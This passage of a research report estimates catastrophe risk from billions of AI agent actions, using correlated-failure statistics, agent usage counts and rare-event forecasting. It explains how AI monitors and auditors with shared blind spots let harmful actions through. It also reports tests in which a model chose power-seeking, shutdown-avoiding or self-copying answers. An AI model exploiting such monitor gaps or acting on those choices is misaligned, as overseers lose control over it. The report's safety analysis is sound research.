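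The low figures in the last column come from the choice of distribution and are not evidence that agents are safe. With a = 0.01, half of the probability lies on values of p more than 10²⁸ times smaller than the mean. Choosing this distribution means being almost sure that the model is harmless while leaving a small chance that it is very dangerous. Anyone who chooses it has to justify that confidence, and a clean record justifies much less confidence than people tend to assume.

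Putting a single value of p into the formula can overstate or understate the risk. With a = 0.1, the median of p is about 170 times smaller than the mean. If n times the mean is 1, the correct chance of at least one catastrophe is 21%. Treating the mean as certain gives 63%, and using the median gives 0.6%.

All of this concerns uncertainty about a level of risk that the actions share. Unrelated differences in risk between actions average out and don't lower the chance of a catastrophe.

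### Blocks of actions and the effective number of trials

Dependence can also be local. An agent that misunderstands its task at the start may repeat the mistake in every later step of the run. Suppose the actions come in blocks of 1,000, and either every action in a block causes a catastrophe or none does. The billion actions make up a million blocks, each with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing, so the chance of at least one catastrophe is 0.1%. A block that fails causes 1,000 catastrophes, so the expected number of catastrophes is still 1.

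The expected number of disasters depends on whether an estimate of p counts failed actions or separate disasters. A thousand deletions that together bring down one server cause one disaster. If each block can cause only one disaster, the expected number is 0.001 and the average risk per action is one in a trillion.

The *effective number of trials* lets us compare these cases. It is the number of independent actions that would give the same chance of at least one catastrophe as the correlated actions do. If that chance is c and the average risk per action is p, the effective number is −ln(1 − c)/p. In every row of the next table, a billion actions carry an average risk of one in a billion each, so the expected number of catastrophes is 1.

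| How the actions depend on each other | Chance of at least one | Average number if any happen | Effective number of trials |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | 63% | 1.6 | 1 billion |
| Uncertain p, a = 0.1 | 21% | 4.7 | 240 million |
| Uncertain p, a = 0.01 | 4.5% | 22 | 46 million |
| Hidden flaw, 1% chance | 1% | 100 | 10 million |
| Blocks of 1,000 | 0.1% | 1,000 | 1 million |
| All share one fate | 1 in a billion | 1 billion | 1 |

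Survey statisticians use a different formula for the effective size of a sample, n/(1 + (n − 1)ρ), where n is the sample size and ρ is the correlation between any two members. *Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?* (Ghanem and Al-Bander, 2026) applies it to groups of AI agents that audit other AI agents. As n grows, the effective size approaches 1/ρ, so if the correlation between auditors is 0.5, any number of them counts as at most two independent auditors.

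In the hidden-flaw example, the correlation between two actions is only about one in 10 million, too small for any test on a few thousand actions to distinguish from zero. But a billion actions share it, so the survey formula gives an effective number of 10 million, the same as in the table. The two measures don't always agree, because the survey formula measures how precisely a sample estimates an average. For the uncertain p with a = 0.1, it gives 91 million instead of 240 million.

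### Correlated choices and correlated outcomes

Copies of one model tend to decide alike in similar situations, but this doesn't necessarily make their failures correlated. If a thousand gamblers all bet on red, their results are independent when each plays at a separate roulette wheel, but they win or lose together when they bet on the same spin.

The clean-up command can fit either case. Suppose copies of a model delete a billion folders of temporary files, one on each of a billion servers, without looking inside first. Whether a deletion does grave harm depends on the server, for instance on whether another program there still reads one of the files. If such facts vary from server to server with no common pattern, the outcomes are independent, and a disaster on one server doesn't change the odds on the others. With a one-in-a-billion risk per deletion, the chance of at least one catastrophe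 is then 63%, even though every copy made the same choice.

Suppose instead that all the servers run the same software package, and that the package has a one-in-a-billion chance of keeping a vital file in the temporary folder. All the copies then share a single risk, so the chance of at least one catastrophe is one in a billion. The copies behave as before, so nobody could tell the two cases apart by studying the model alone.

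Identical choices affect how many copies take the risk. If the copies decided separately and half of them checked the folder before deleting it, only 500 million would delete it unchecked, and the chance of at least one catastrophe would be 39%. If all copies of a version make the same choice, and developers think before release that checking and not checking are equally likely, the chance is half of 63%, or about 32%. Once they learn that the version doesn't check, the chance rises to 63%.

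Copies can also share a mistake about the odds. Suppose they all put the risk at one in a billion per action, and there is a 1% chance that the true figure is a thousand times higher. Over a billion actions, that possibility raises the chance of at least one catastrophe only from 63% to 64%, but it raises the expected number of catastrophes from 1 to 11. The increase comes from the unlikely case in which every copy is wrong, and someone who looked only at the chance of at least one catastrophe would miss it.

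### Harm that takes many failures at once

When harm requires more than one failure, correlation instead raises the risk. Esary and colleagues also show that the chance of all components in an associated set failing is at least the product of their individual chances of failure. For rare failures, it can be far higher.

Suppose 1,000 copies of a model each control one part of an electricity network, which collapses if 100 or more copies fail. During a heatwave, each copy has a 1 in 1,000 chance of failing. If the copies fail independently, the chance of a collapse is below 10⁻¹⁵⁰. If they all fail together or not at all, it is 1 in 1,000. Even if only a tenth of each copy's risk comes from a cause they all share, the chance of a collapse is about 1 in 10,000.

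Collapse can be more likely when failures are partly correlated than when they are fully correlated. Suppose the copies work in ten groups of 100, and each group succeeds or fails as a unit. One failed group is enough to bring down the network, so the chance of collapse is about 1%, ten times higher than if all 1,000 copies succeed or fail together. No pattern of dependence can push it above 1%, because the expected number of failed copies is 1, and if 100 or more copies failed more than 1% of the time, the average would be above 1.

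Some harms build up gradually, with no sharp threshold. When many agents trade in a market, the price reflects roughly an average of their estimates, and independent errors largely cancel out. If each error has variance v and any two have correlation ρ, the variance of the average of n errors is v(ρ + (1 − ρ)/n). This never falls below ρv, the shared part, however many agents trade. *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems* (2026), a study of language-model agents in financial markets, likewise predicts that the correlated part of the risk persists as the number of agents grows.

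### Safeguards that fail together

Developers often combine several safeguards so that harm occurs only if all of them fail. *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (Dung and Mai, 2025) considers ten techniques for keeping an AI system safe, each with a 10% chance of failing. If the failures are independent, the chance that all ten fail is one in 10 billion. If the techniques always fail together, the chance is 10%, and a single technique with a 1% failure rate would be a tenth as likely to fail as all ten combined. Even if only 1% of each technique's failures come from a cause that defeats all ten, the chance that all ten fail is about 1 in 1,000, which is 10 million times higher than if the failures were independent.

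For two safeguards that each fail with probability q and have correlation ρ, the chance that both fail is q² + ρq(1 − q). Li works through an example with two steps that each fail 5% of the time and a correlation of about 0.3, the average measured in tests of six language models. The chance that at least one step fails is 8.3%, about 15% lower than if the failures were independent. The chance that both fail is 1.7%, or 6.7 times the chance under independence. Correlation therefore makes a chain in which every step has to work more reliable, but it makes a pair of safeguards that back each other up less reliable.

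Correlation matters more when failures are rarer. With the same correlation of 0.3 and a failure rate of 1 in 1,000, joint failure is about 300 times more likely than if failures were independent. The effect is smaller in an example from Bhardwaj and colleagues, where failures are common. Three agents each succeed 61% of the time and decide by majority. The majority would fail 34% of the time if the agents failed independently, and about 37% of the time under a plausible failure pattern with the correlation the researchers measured.

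Nuclear engineers have long used the *beta-factor model* for this problem. It divides each component's failures into independent ones and those from a common cause that disables the whole group. The beta factor is the common-cause share. *Per-State Signatures and Mean Time-to-Failure* (2026) credits the idea to Fleming and says it is still the default in standards such as IEC 61508, which covers the safety of electronic control systems. Suppose two emergency pumps each fail to start 1 time in 1,000. If their failures were independent, both would fail 1 time in a million. With a beta factor of 10%, the common cause alone disables both pumps 1 time in 10,000, or 100 times as often. Adding a third pump of the same type would leave this figure almost unchanged.

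An AI monitor, a program that checks an agent's actions before they take effect, can have the same weakness. Suppose an agent attempts one catastrophic action in a million, and the monitor misses 1 in 1,000 of the harmful actions that developers test it on. Multiplying the two gives one missed catastrophe per billion actions. But suppose a tenth of the agent's harmful actions are of a kind that the monitor never recognises, and the tests included none of these. The monitor then misses 10.1% of harmful actions, and about one catastrophe gets through per 10 million actions. At a billion actions a day, that means about 100 catastrophes a day instead of one. Training the monitor to miss only one in a million of the familiar kinds would barely help, because nearly all the remaining risk comes from the kind it never recognises.

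Adding more monitors with the same blind spot doesn't help either. Ghanem and Al-Bander show that if all reviewers share a cause of failure with the agent they review, the chance that a fault escapes never falls below the probability of that cause, no matter how many reviewers there are. In their main example, they assume that 90% of a same-family auditor's misses share a cause with the agent's failures. An ordinary internal audit, with a human team, a second agent and the provider's logs, then reveals only 5.9% of the faults it could in principle see. Because of that assumption, the example illustrates the mechanism and doesn't estimate how real audits perform. Ghanem and Al-Bander also note that reviewers with nothing in common can still miss the same faults because some faults are hard for everyone to spot.

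The common cause can lie outside the safeguards. *Physics in Safety and Safety in Physics* (2026), which draws lessons from the Large Hadron Collider particle accelerator, notes that two separate barriers can fail together if they share a sensor, power supply, network, software process or maintenance procedure. It recommends barriers that measure different physical quantities and use different technologies and power sources. For AI agents, the equivalent might be a monitor that uses a different model from the agent and reads the server's records instead of the agent's account of what it did.

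The rule that combines the safeguards can also be a common cause of failure. Tunctürk and colleagues had three language models read hazard statements from European Chemicals Agency pages and take a majority vote. When they assumed that the other two models failed whenever the best one did, the upper estimate of the system's failure rate rose only from 6.1% to 7.1%, because most of the system's failures came from the two weaker models outvoting the best one. When they instead assumed that the program counting the votes failed on 5% of inputs, the estimate rose to 10.8%. The test covered only nine substances, so these figures are rough. But every answer passes through the vote counter, so adding models cannot make up for its errors.

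### Failures that trigger other failures

Agents can also cause each other's failures. One agent may write a false figure into a shared file, and others may act on it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) warns that errors can spread between agents that work together, but notes that evidence from deployed systems is still limited.

In a simple model, each failure triggers r further failures on average, and each of those triggers r more. If r is below 1, the average total, counting the first failure, is 1 + r + r² + … = 1/(1 − r). At r = 0.9, that is ten failures.

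The effect on the chance of at least one catastrophe depends on what p measures. If p is the rate at which failures start, the chance is still 63%, because a failure has to start before it can spread, but the expected number of failures rises from 1 to 10. If p is the rate of all failures, including triggered ones, the expected number is still 1, but only a tenth of them are initial failures, so the chance of at least one falls to 9.5%. Tests of single agents in isolation estimate the starting rate, while a count of all incidents in a working system gives the total rate. Treating a starting rate as a total would make the expected harm look a tenth of its true size.

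Contagion also makes very large clusters possible. If the number of failures that each one triggers follows a Poisson distribution, then at r = 0.9 one initial failure has about a 1.7% chance of growing into a cluster of 100 or more failures. If r is above 1, a cascade may not stop until it runs out of agents to affect or someone intervenes. At r = 1.5, with the same distribution, this happens after about 58% of initial failures.

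A cascade can spread outside AI systems. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) argues that a single consequential action could start failures that continue through existing links between organisations, markets and infrastructure, with no AI directing them. It also says that showing such a cascade to be possible requires specifying the initial action, how the failure spreads and which barriers would have to fail, so a value of r chosen without those details is a guess.

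Past failures could cluster because they spread from agent to agent or because the agents share a flaw, and the two causes need different remedies. Cutting the connections between agents stops failures from spreading but leaves a shared flaw in every copy of the model. Running several different models limits how many agents one flaw affects, but an error in one agent can still reach the others if they rely on each other's output.

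## How many actions agents take, and how many could do grave harm

The tables so far assume a billion agent actions a day. Nobody publishes a worldwide count that could confirm this figure. A few companies count tool calls on their own services, and several report how much text their models process, which can be converted into a rough number of actions. There is less evidence on how many of those actions could do grave harm.

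### Partial counts

The most direct count covers coding agents on OpenRouter, a service that passes developers' requests to models from many companies. Fireworks AI, which sells computing for running models, reports 42.2 million tool calls a week, or about six million a day, citing OpenRouter. Fireworks has an interest in showing strong demand. The figure covers only one kind of agent on one platform, so it is a lower bound on the number of actions agents take worldwide.

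Other sources report growth without a total. The Agentic AI Foundation's *MCP Usage Surged as the Protocol Went Stateless* (2026) covers the Model Context Protocol (MCP), the leading open standard for connecting agents to outside programs. Tool calls that ChatGPT users made through MCP more than doubled in August 2026, reaching 98 times their January level. The post doesn't give the January number, so the total can't be calculated. It does give a total for Resend, an email service, which received over a million MCP calls in a month, or more than 30,000 a day.

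Anthropic analysed about 400,000 sessions of Claude Code, its coding agent, from about 235,000 people between October 2025 and April 2026. It reports that users spend an average of 20 hours a week with the tool. Estimating the worldwide number of calls from this sample would also require the total number of users and the average number of calls per hour.

The market research firm IDC (2025) forecasts that over a billion agents will take more than 217 billion actions a day by 2029, or about 217 each. The forecast deserves little weight. IDC also expects those agents to consume 3.7 "TeraTokens/Calls" (3.7 trillion) a day. If the unit is tokens, the words and word pieces that language models read and write, that is 17 tokens per action, too few to read even a short instruction.

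### From tokens to actions

Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai (2026), reported in *I/O 2026* that the company processed 9.7 trillion tokens a month two years earlier, roughly 480 trillion a month in May 2025 and over 3.2 quadrillion a month in May 2026. The volume grew 6.7-fold in the last year, close to the sevenfold growth in the earlier example. About 19 billion tokens a minute of the May 2026 volume went through Google's APIs, which other companies' software uses to access its models.

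Three steps turn the monthly total into actions.

1. 3.2 quadrillion tokens a month is about 100 trillion a day.
2. If agents account for 10% to 50% of these, they use 10 trillion to 50 trillion tokens a day.
3. If an agent uses 10,000 to 100,000 tokens per action, Google's models take between 100 million actions a day (10 trillion divided by 100,000) and 5 billion (50 trillion divided by 10,000).

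Agents use many tokens per action, even for a simple step such as deleting a folder, because the model rereads almost everything before each step. According to SaaStr's *Agents Just Passed Humans in Token Usage*, a single turn includes descriptions of the available tools, instructions for particular skills, and the reasoning and tool calls that go back and forth. Suppose a run begins with 20,000 tokens of instructions and code, and every step adds 2,000 more. The model then reads 38,000 tokens at the tenth step and 118,000 at the fiftieth. Over 50 steps it reads 3.45 million tokens, or 69,000 per action. The run contains only 118,000 different tokens, so about 97% of what the model reads is text it has already read.

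Measured figures are close to this. Tom's Hardware's *AI agents use 5x more tokens than humans as cached prompts explode* reports that over 85% of agent tokens on OpenRouter come from cached prompts, which are text stored from an earlier step. It also reports that a call centre consultancy found 96% of its agents' input on Claude Code was old conversation. Pichai didn't specify whether Google's total includes cached tokens. If it doesn't, each action uses far fewer of the tokens Google counts, and the number of actions could be six or seven times higher than calculated above.

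The same OpenRouter data can replace the guess in step 2, at least for API traffic. OpenRouter sorts its customers' access keys into agentic, human and mixed, using signals such as how often they call tools and how long they wait between requests. In August 2026, agentic keys used 7.3 trillion tokens and human keys used 1.4 trillion, so agents used 84% of the two groups' total. Counting the mixed group would change this share, and OpenRouter's customers, who are mostly developers, may use agents more than Google's do. Pichai's 19 billion tokens a minute is 27 trillion a day, and 84% of that is 23 trillion. Google's own programmers used another 3 trillion a day through its AI developer tools, probably mostly through agents. Together that makes 26 trillion a day, a quarter of Google's total and near the middle of the assumed range. Agents in Google's consumer products would add to it.

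Step 3 can also be roughly checked against OpenRouter. According to SaaStr's *The Real Data on AI Agents*, the platform processes over a trillion tokens a day, or over 7 trillion a week. Dividing 7 trillion by the 42.2 million tool calls coding agents make each week gives about 170,000 tokens per call. That is too high, because many of the tokens come from people chatting. *How are AI agents used?* cites a finding that tool-calling made up about 15% of OpenRouter's tokens in late 2025. Counting only that 15% gives about 25,000 tokens per call, which is within the assumed range. These figures may describe different months, and the true number could be lower because the call count leaves out agents that don't write code.

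With 26 trillion agent tokens a day, the range for Google in May 2026 narrows to between 260 million and 2.6 billion actions a day. At 25,000 tokens per action, the estimate is about a billion, which matches the round figure in the tables by coincidence. Volume has grown since then. By Google's earnings call for the third quarter of 2026, its APIs were processing 32 billion tokens a minute, according to AdExchanger's *Google Earned More Than $100 Billion In Ad Revenue Last Quarter*. On the same assumptions, the API traffic alone would now represent between 390 million and 3.9 billion actions a day.

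Google accounts for only part of the world's AI use. PitchBook's *Machine Economy Rising* (2026) puts both OpenAI and Google's parent company above 15 billion API tokens a minute. In EconoTimes' *Tencent Executive Links China’s 500 Trillion Daily Token Calls to AI Growth* (2026), a Tencent executive says that China averaged more than 500 trillion tokens a day by July 2026, about five times Google's total in May. Nobody has measured what share of the Chinese tokens agents use, so converting them into a number of actions would be rash. But even a small share would add hundreds of millions of actions a day. An estimate of a billion actions a day worldwide is therefore more likely too low than too high, and ten billion is possible.

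Growth in tokens is a poor guide to growth in actions, because agents reread more per action in longer runs. In the example above, doubling the run from 50 steps to 100 would raise the tokens per action from 69,000 to 119,000.

### Actions that nobody can undo

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) is the best published evidence on what agents' tool calls do. Its researchers randomly sampled 998,481 tool calls from the company's public API and had Claude, Anthropic's own model, read each one with the instructions and conversation that led up to it. Claude judged how much harm a mistake could do, how independently the agent was working, whether a person was involved and whether the action was reversible. It scored risk from 1, where a mistake would have no consequences, to 10, where the call could cause substantial harm.

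Only 0.8% of the calls appeared to be irreversible. Anthropic gives the example of emailing a customer. A person seemed to be involved in some way in 73% of calls, and 80% seemed to come from agents with at least one safeguard, such as restricted permissions or a requirement for human approval. Software engineering accounted for nearly half of all calls. The researchers also grouped similar calls and averaged their risk scores. The groups with the highest averages included planting hidden code to steal access keys (6.0), moving containers of sodium and reactive chemicals in laboratories (4.8), showing patients' medical records to users (4.4) and installing bug fixes on live websites (3.6).

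Some of the limits Anthropic lists affect the 0.8% more than others. Sampling error is negligible with nearly a million calls, but classification error may not be. If Claude wrongly marked one in 200 reversible calls as irreversible, those mistakes would account for 0.5 of the 0.8 percentage points, but the share would be too low if it missed some irreversible calls. The model couldn't tell real work from tests, and Anthropic thinks several of the riskiest groups were security exercises. The model also couldn't tell whether the trades Claude ordered took place.

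The measured rate of human involvement is an upper bound. When the researchers checked by hand, Claude was nearly always right that no person was involved. But it sometimes found a person where there was none, for example when a program was analysing a user's message. A person seemed to take part in 87% of calls on the simplest tasks and 67% on the most complex, which are harder to supervise. Claude Code users with fewer than 50 sessions let the agent run without any approvals in about 20% of sessions, and those with 750 sessions did so in over 40%. But the experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, which suggests that many of them were still watching.

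Two further limits matter for catastrophes in particular. First, a sample of a million calls is likely to miss very rare ones. Suppose one call in 10 million could shut down a hospital. The sample would have about a 10% chance of containing at least one, while a billion calls a day would contain about 100. To protect privacy, Anthropic also leaves out groups with too few calls or too few customers, which removes the unusual deployments where a rare danger might be. Second, the researchers had to judge each call by itself, but a series of edits that are each easy to undo can add up to a change that is hard to undo.

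Whether an action can be undone also doesn't settle how dangerous it is. Nobody can take back an email that confirms a dinner reservation, but it does no harm. An operator can reset a power grid's safety thresholds in seconds, but by then the grid may have run for hours with them set too high. PocketOS got its deleted database back, but only after a 30-hour outage. Even a call that only reads data can do serious harm if it shows medical records to the wrong person. So 0.8% is a starting point for the share of calls that could do grave harm, and the true share could be higher or lower. Most irreversible calls are probably trivial, which would make the dangerous share much smaller.

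### Tools that act rather than read

Anthropic sampled calls, while *How are AI agents used?* examined the tools available to agents. The paper's data come from public MCP servers, small programs that offer tools to agents through the MCP standard. A search of GitHub, where developers publish code, and Smithery, a registry of MCP servers, found 73,338 candidates. Removing duplicates, servers without any stars from users and things that weren't servers left 19,388 servers with 177,436 tools. A language model classified each tool by whether it reads data, analyses data or changes something outside the agent. Fourteen people with advanced degrees in machine learning each checked 100 tools and agreed with the model 81% of the time.

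To estimate use, the study matched 3,854 of the servers to monthly download counts from the two main software package registries. The share of downloads going to tools that act rose from 27% in November 2024 to 65% in February 2026, and browser control and general computer use drove much of the rise. Monthly downloads grew from about 80,000 to 14 million in roughly the last 13 months of that period. The UK AI Security Institute, where the study's author works, tracks monthly installations on a dashboard.

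Downloads are only a proxy for use, because an agent may call an installed tool ten thousand times or never. The figures leave out copies already stored on a computer, servers that run remotely and tools that companies build for themselves. The study also had to assume that installing a server meant using each of its tools once. Installing a server with one tool for deleting files and nine for reading them therefore counts as one download of a tool that acts and nine of tools that read, whatever the agent does afterwards. The figures of 65% of downloads and 0.8% of calls don't contradict each other, because installations and calls are different things and people can undo most of what an acting tool does, such as editing a file.

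The study also estimated the stakes, using a US government survey in which workers rated how much their decisions affect other people, money and reputations. Most acting tools belonged to occupations in the middle of that scale, such as systems administration. In high-stakes occupations, the tools tended to do lower-stakes work. Medical tools, for example, processed images but did not authorise prescriptions. Finance was the exception, with more acting tools than its stakes would predict. The number of public servers that can make payments rose from 47 in January 2025 to 1,578 in February 2026. According to PitchBook, the payments company Stripe reports that agents now send 70% of the command-line requests to its API.

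This kind of classification fails for general-purpose tools, because the same mouse click can open a recipe or confirm a bank transfer. Servers that can take actions accounted for 94% of downloads of general-purpose servers. As agents shift to general-purpose tools, it becomes harder to tell from a tool's name what a call could do, so counting dangerous calls requires examining the calls themselves and the systems they reach.

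### From a billion calls to the dangerous ones

At Anthropic's rate of 0.8%, a billion calls a day would include 8 million irreversible ones. If people were absent from these as often as from calls in general, about 2.2 million a day would be unsupervised. Anthropic doesn't report how many irreversible calls are unsupervised, so the real number could be anywhere from zero to 8 million. Approval may well be required more often for irreversible steps, which would put the number below 2.2 million.

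Nobody has measured how many of the 8 million daily calls could do grave harm. If one in a thousand could, that would be 8,000 a day.

A risk can be stated per call, per irreversible call, or per run. If all the risk lies in the 0.8% of calls that are irreversible, the risk per irreversible call is 125 times the risk per call, since 1 divided by 0.008 is 125. If only 80% of the risk lies there, the factor is 100, and the average risk of the remaining calls is about a fifth of the average for all calls. The expected number of catastrophes stays the same whichever unit is used, as long as p and n use the same one. The table shows this for a risk of one in a trillion per call, with 50 calls to a run and 25,000 tokens to a call. In the second and third rows, all the risk lies in the calls counted there.

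| Unit | Units per day | Risk per unit |
|---|---|---|
| Any tool call | 1 billion | 1 in 1 trillion |
| Irreversible call | 8 million | 1 in 8 billion |
| Call that could do grave harm (1 in 1,000 irreversible calls) | 8,000 | 1 in 8 million |
| Run | 20 million | 1 in 20 billion |
| Token | 25 trillion | 1 in 25 quadrillion |

Each row gives an expected 0.001 catastrophes a day and a 31% chance of at least one in a year. The risks of one in 25 quadrillion and one in 8 million describe the same agents on the same day, though only the second sounds like something a safety engineer would look into.

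Some units are still more practical than others. Mistakes tend to repeat within a run, so runs are closer to independent than calls are. Risk per irreversible call is easier to measure than risk per call, because testers can skip steps that couldn't go badly wrong. It also carries over better across settings. An agent that reads 50 files before each deletion has a much lower risk per call than one that reads two, but it may be no safer.

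### If nearly every action is harmless

One objection to figures in the billions is that they exaggerate the danger, because agents mostly read files, run tests and search the web, and hardly any of these actions could hurt anyone.

The objection is right about the actions, and the one-in-a-billion chance in the clean-up example was for a deletion, not for every kind of call. If that chance applies only to the 8 million irreversible calls, the expected number of catastrophes falls from one a day to 0.008 a day, or one every 125 days on average.

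The risk is much lower with 99.2% of the calls removed, but over a year it still comes to 2.9 expected catastrophes and a 95% chance of at least one. The chance passes 50% after 87 days. For Google alone, the first and wider range of 100 million to 5 billion actions a day implies 800,000 to 40 million irreversible calls a day. At a one-in-a-billion risk per call, the chance of at least one catastrophe in a year would lie between 25% and almost 100%, so the uncertainty about n matters a great deal here.

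If only 8,000 calls a day could do grave harm, the objection looks stronger. At a risk of one in a billion each, they would cause a catastrophe about once in 340 years on average, a yearly chance of 0.3%. But the one-in-a-billion figure described a routine deletion that almost certainly affects nothing important, and there is no good reason to apply it to these calls. A command to a machine that keeps people alive has less room for error. If each of the 8,000 calls carried a one-in-a-million risk, the yearly chance would again be 95%. So the harmlessness of most actions shows that the total risk is low only if we also know that the remaining ones are both few and very safe. Anthropic's data make it plausible that they are few, but don't include a measured risk for any of them.

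The share of actions that are harmless may also shrink. Anthropic expects agents to move into work with higher stakes than fixing bugs, and the growth in payment tools is consistent with that shift. If the irreversible share doubled to 1.6% while volume rose sevenfold, the number of irreversible calls would grow fourteenfold.

Because most calls are harmless, checking only the irreversible ones would take far less labor. If a person took ten seconds over each call, approving a billion calls a day would occupy about 350,000 people working eight hours without a break, while approving only the 8 million irreversible ones would take about 2,800. However, a person or system has to identify those calls before they run, and if it misses 1% of them, 80,000 irreversible calls a day run without review.

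## Experiments that measure rare failures and extrapolate them

The risk per call is harder to measure than the number of calls because the failures are so rare. Researchers have tried to estimate it by extending a trend from small tests to larger numbers of calls, and by altering the model to make the failure common and then correcting for the alteration.

### The cost of plain sampling

The obvious way to measure p is to run the model many times and count the failures. A failure with probability p happens about once in 1/p runs, so seeing a one-in-a-billion failure takes about a billion runs, and one failure gives only a rough estimate of the rate. The estimate's typical relative error is one divided by the square root of the number of failures, so an estimate good to 10% needs about 100 failures. For a one-in-a-billion failure, that means about 100 billion runs, as Yang, Mittal and colleagues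 (2026) note in *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment*. If each run makes 50 calls of 25,000 tokens, those runs would use as many tokens as Google's models process in 39 months at their May 2026 rate.

These experiments also need a judge, usually another language model, to decide whether each run failed. If one run in a billion is a real failure and the judge wrongly flags one harmless run in a million, a billion runs produce about a thousand false alarms for each real one.

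OpenAI tests its models in a simulated deployment with realistic prompts. According to *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (2026), this simulation can no longer measure how often an event happens once the event is rare enough.

A failure can be rare because it needs an unusual input, such as a blank setting that points a clean-up command at the wrong folder. It can also be rare on an ordinary input, because a model picks each token partly at random and may occasionally choose a bad continuation. Testing each input once doesn't separate these cases, because a run without a failure doesn't show how likely the model was to fail on that input.

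### Elicitation probabilities

Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), most of them at Anthropic, estimate the *elicitation probability* of each input, or query, in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*. This is the chance that the model shows a given bad behaviour when it answers the query once. A query that gets a harmless answer may still have an elicitation probability of one in a million, so the estimate gives more information than the answer alone.

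A language model assigns a probability to every possible next token, so the chance that it writes a particular sentence is the product of the probabilities of that sentence's tokens. Calculating this can take little compute, because the sentence never has to appear in a sample. The calculation leaves out other wordings of the same harmful content. In most of their experiments, Jones and colleagues used one fixed harmful sentence, or a key word in it, for each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological subjects. For a smaller set of tests, they sampled each query 100 to 500 times and counted the harmful responses.

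They then define three measures of risk for a deployment of n queries. The table shows each measure for two invented sets of 10,000 queries.

| Measure | Definition | One query at 50%, the rest at zero | Every query at 1 in 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worst-query risk | Highest elicitation probability among the n queries | 50% | 0.01% |
| Behaviour frequency | Share of queries above a chosen threshold (here 10%) | 1 in 10,000 | 0 |
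| Aggregate risk | Chance of at least one bad answer if the model answers each query once | 50% | 63% |

Aggregate risk is 1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)…(1 − pₙ), the formula for independent actions with elicitation probabilities in place of per-action risks. A search for dangerous queries would miss the case in the right-hand column, where no single query looks alarming but at least one bad answer is more likely than not.

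### Extending a straight line

All three measures depend mostly on the highest elicitation probabilities, and a deployment of a million queries will contain queries that a test of a thousand did not. To forecast the highest probabilities in deployment, Jones and colleagues use *extreme value theory*, the branch of statistics that deals with the largest of many values. For a wide range of distributions, the largest values follow one of three standard patterns, and the researchers assume that theirs follow the Gumbel pattern.

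To make the forecast, the researchers take the ten highest elicitation probabilities in the test set and convert each probability p to a score, −ln(−ln p). They plot each score against the logarithm of the share of queries that score at least as high. Under the Gumbel pattern, the points lie close to a straight line, so the researchers fit a line and extend it to shares too small to observe in the test set.

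Each tenfold increase in queries multiplies the logarithm of the highest elicitation probability by the same fraction. Suppose that among 1,000 test queries the tenth highest probability is 10⁻¹⁰ and the highest is 10⁻⁸. Ignoring the minus sign, the exponent has shrunk from 10 to 8, a factor of 0.8. This example draws the line through two points instead of ten. At 10,000 queries the exponent should be 6.4, and at 100,000 it should be 5.1, which is a probability of about 8 in a million. At a billion queries it would be 2.1, or 0.8%.

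The line is sensitive to luck. If the highest test query had come out at 10⁻⁸·⁵, the factor would be 0.85, and the forecast would be about ten times lower at 100,000 queries and 13 times lower at a billion. Most of this error is already present at 100,000 queries, provided the points follow a line.

The forecast assumes that the highest elicitation probabilities keep following the fitted line beyond the measured range. Jones and colleagues support this assumption partly by analogy with the regular way language models improve with more training, and partly by the fit. When they measured elicitation probabilities by repeated sampling, many of the extreme values fell near a line, but not all. The line also implies that, with enough queries, some query will elicit the behaviour almost every time it is tried. If a safeguard caps the probability well below that, the forecast will be too high. It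 will be too low if one query in a million triggers the behaviour by a different mechanism, because the top ten of a thousand ordinary queries won't reveal that mechanism.

### How accurate the forecasts were

In the main test, the researchers used 100, 500 or 1,000 queries to forecast the highest elicitation probability among 10,000 to 90,000 other queries. They generated 100,000 queries for each of the 19 subjects and tested Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3 Haiku and the two base models behind them. The forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time, and 86% of the time when extrapolating from 900 queries to 90,000.

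A simpler method, which fits a bell curve to all the scores and reads the extremes off the curve, underestimated the risk in 72% of cases, compared with 34% for the straight line. This difference matters more for safety than average accuracy does, because an underestimate can make a developer think a system is safer than it is.

The forecasts were off by an average of 1.7 orders of magnitude, or about fiftyfold. If that average covers the same forecasts as the 72%, the remaining 28% must have been off by more than 2,000-fold on average. The absolute errors averaged less than two percentage points because most of the probabilities were tiny, but tiny probabilities add up over billions of actions. Increasing the test set from 100 queries to 1,000 cut the average error by about 0.7 orders of magnitude.

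Forecasts of behaviour frequency did better, with an average error of about 0.8 orders of magnitude, or sixfold. The bell curve's error on these forecasts rose from 3.3 to 4.0 orders of magnitude as the test set grew from 100 to 1,000 queries. The extra data presumably made the curve fit the middle of the distribution more closely, which does not make it more accurate at the extremes.

Aggregate risk is the measure closest to the chance of at least one catastrophe. To test forecasts of it at up to 500,000 queries, the researchers drew repeatedly from the 100,000 they had. Forecasts from 1,000 queries were off by an average of 1.3 orders of magnitude, or about twentyfold, compared with 2.5 orders of magnitude for the bell-curve forecasts. A twentyfold error could turn a 4% chance into an 80% one.

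The smaller experiment, which sampled Claude 3.5 Haiku repeatedly and checked the outputs for harmful content that was generally correct, gave the most accurate forecasts. They were off by a factor of about 1.5 on average, though the deployments had at most 10,000 queries. When no test query had an elicitation probability above 50% but some deployment query did, the forecast predicted this 75% of the time.

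### Power-seeking choices

Jones and colleagues also tried the method on behaviour that nobody was trying to provoke. They had a model write about 100,000 system prompts, the standing instructions a business gives a model, for assistants in fields such as sales, medicine and law. Claude 3.5 Sonnet then answered multiple-choice questions under each prompt. There were 41 questions on seeking power, 33 on avoiding shutdown and 33 on copying itself or important information elsewhere. The elicitation probability was the chance that Claude picked the misaligned answer.

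The straight line's forecast of the highest probability was off by 5 percentage points on average, compared with 12 for the bell curve. Its advantage was smaller, with errors of 14 and 18 points, on questions where no test prompt had pushed the probability of the misaligned answer above 50%. Those are the questions a developer would need to forecast. When the researchers combined the answers to ten questions into one score, the two methods did about equally well. The straight line's clearest success was again in forecasting how many prompts would cross 50% when none had done so in the test. Its error there averaged about one order of magnitude, compared with four for the bell curve.

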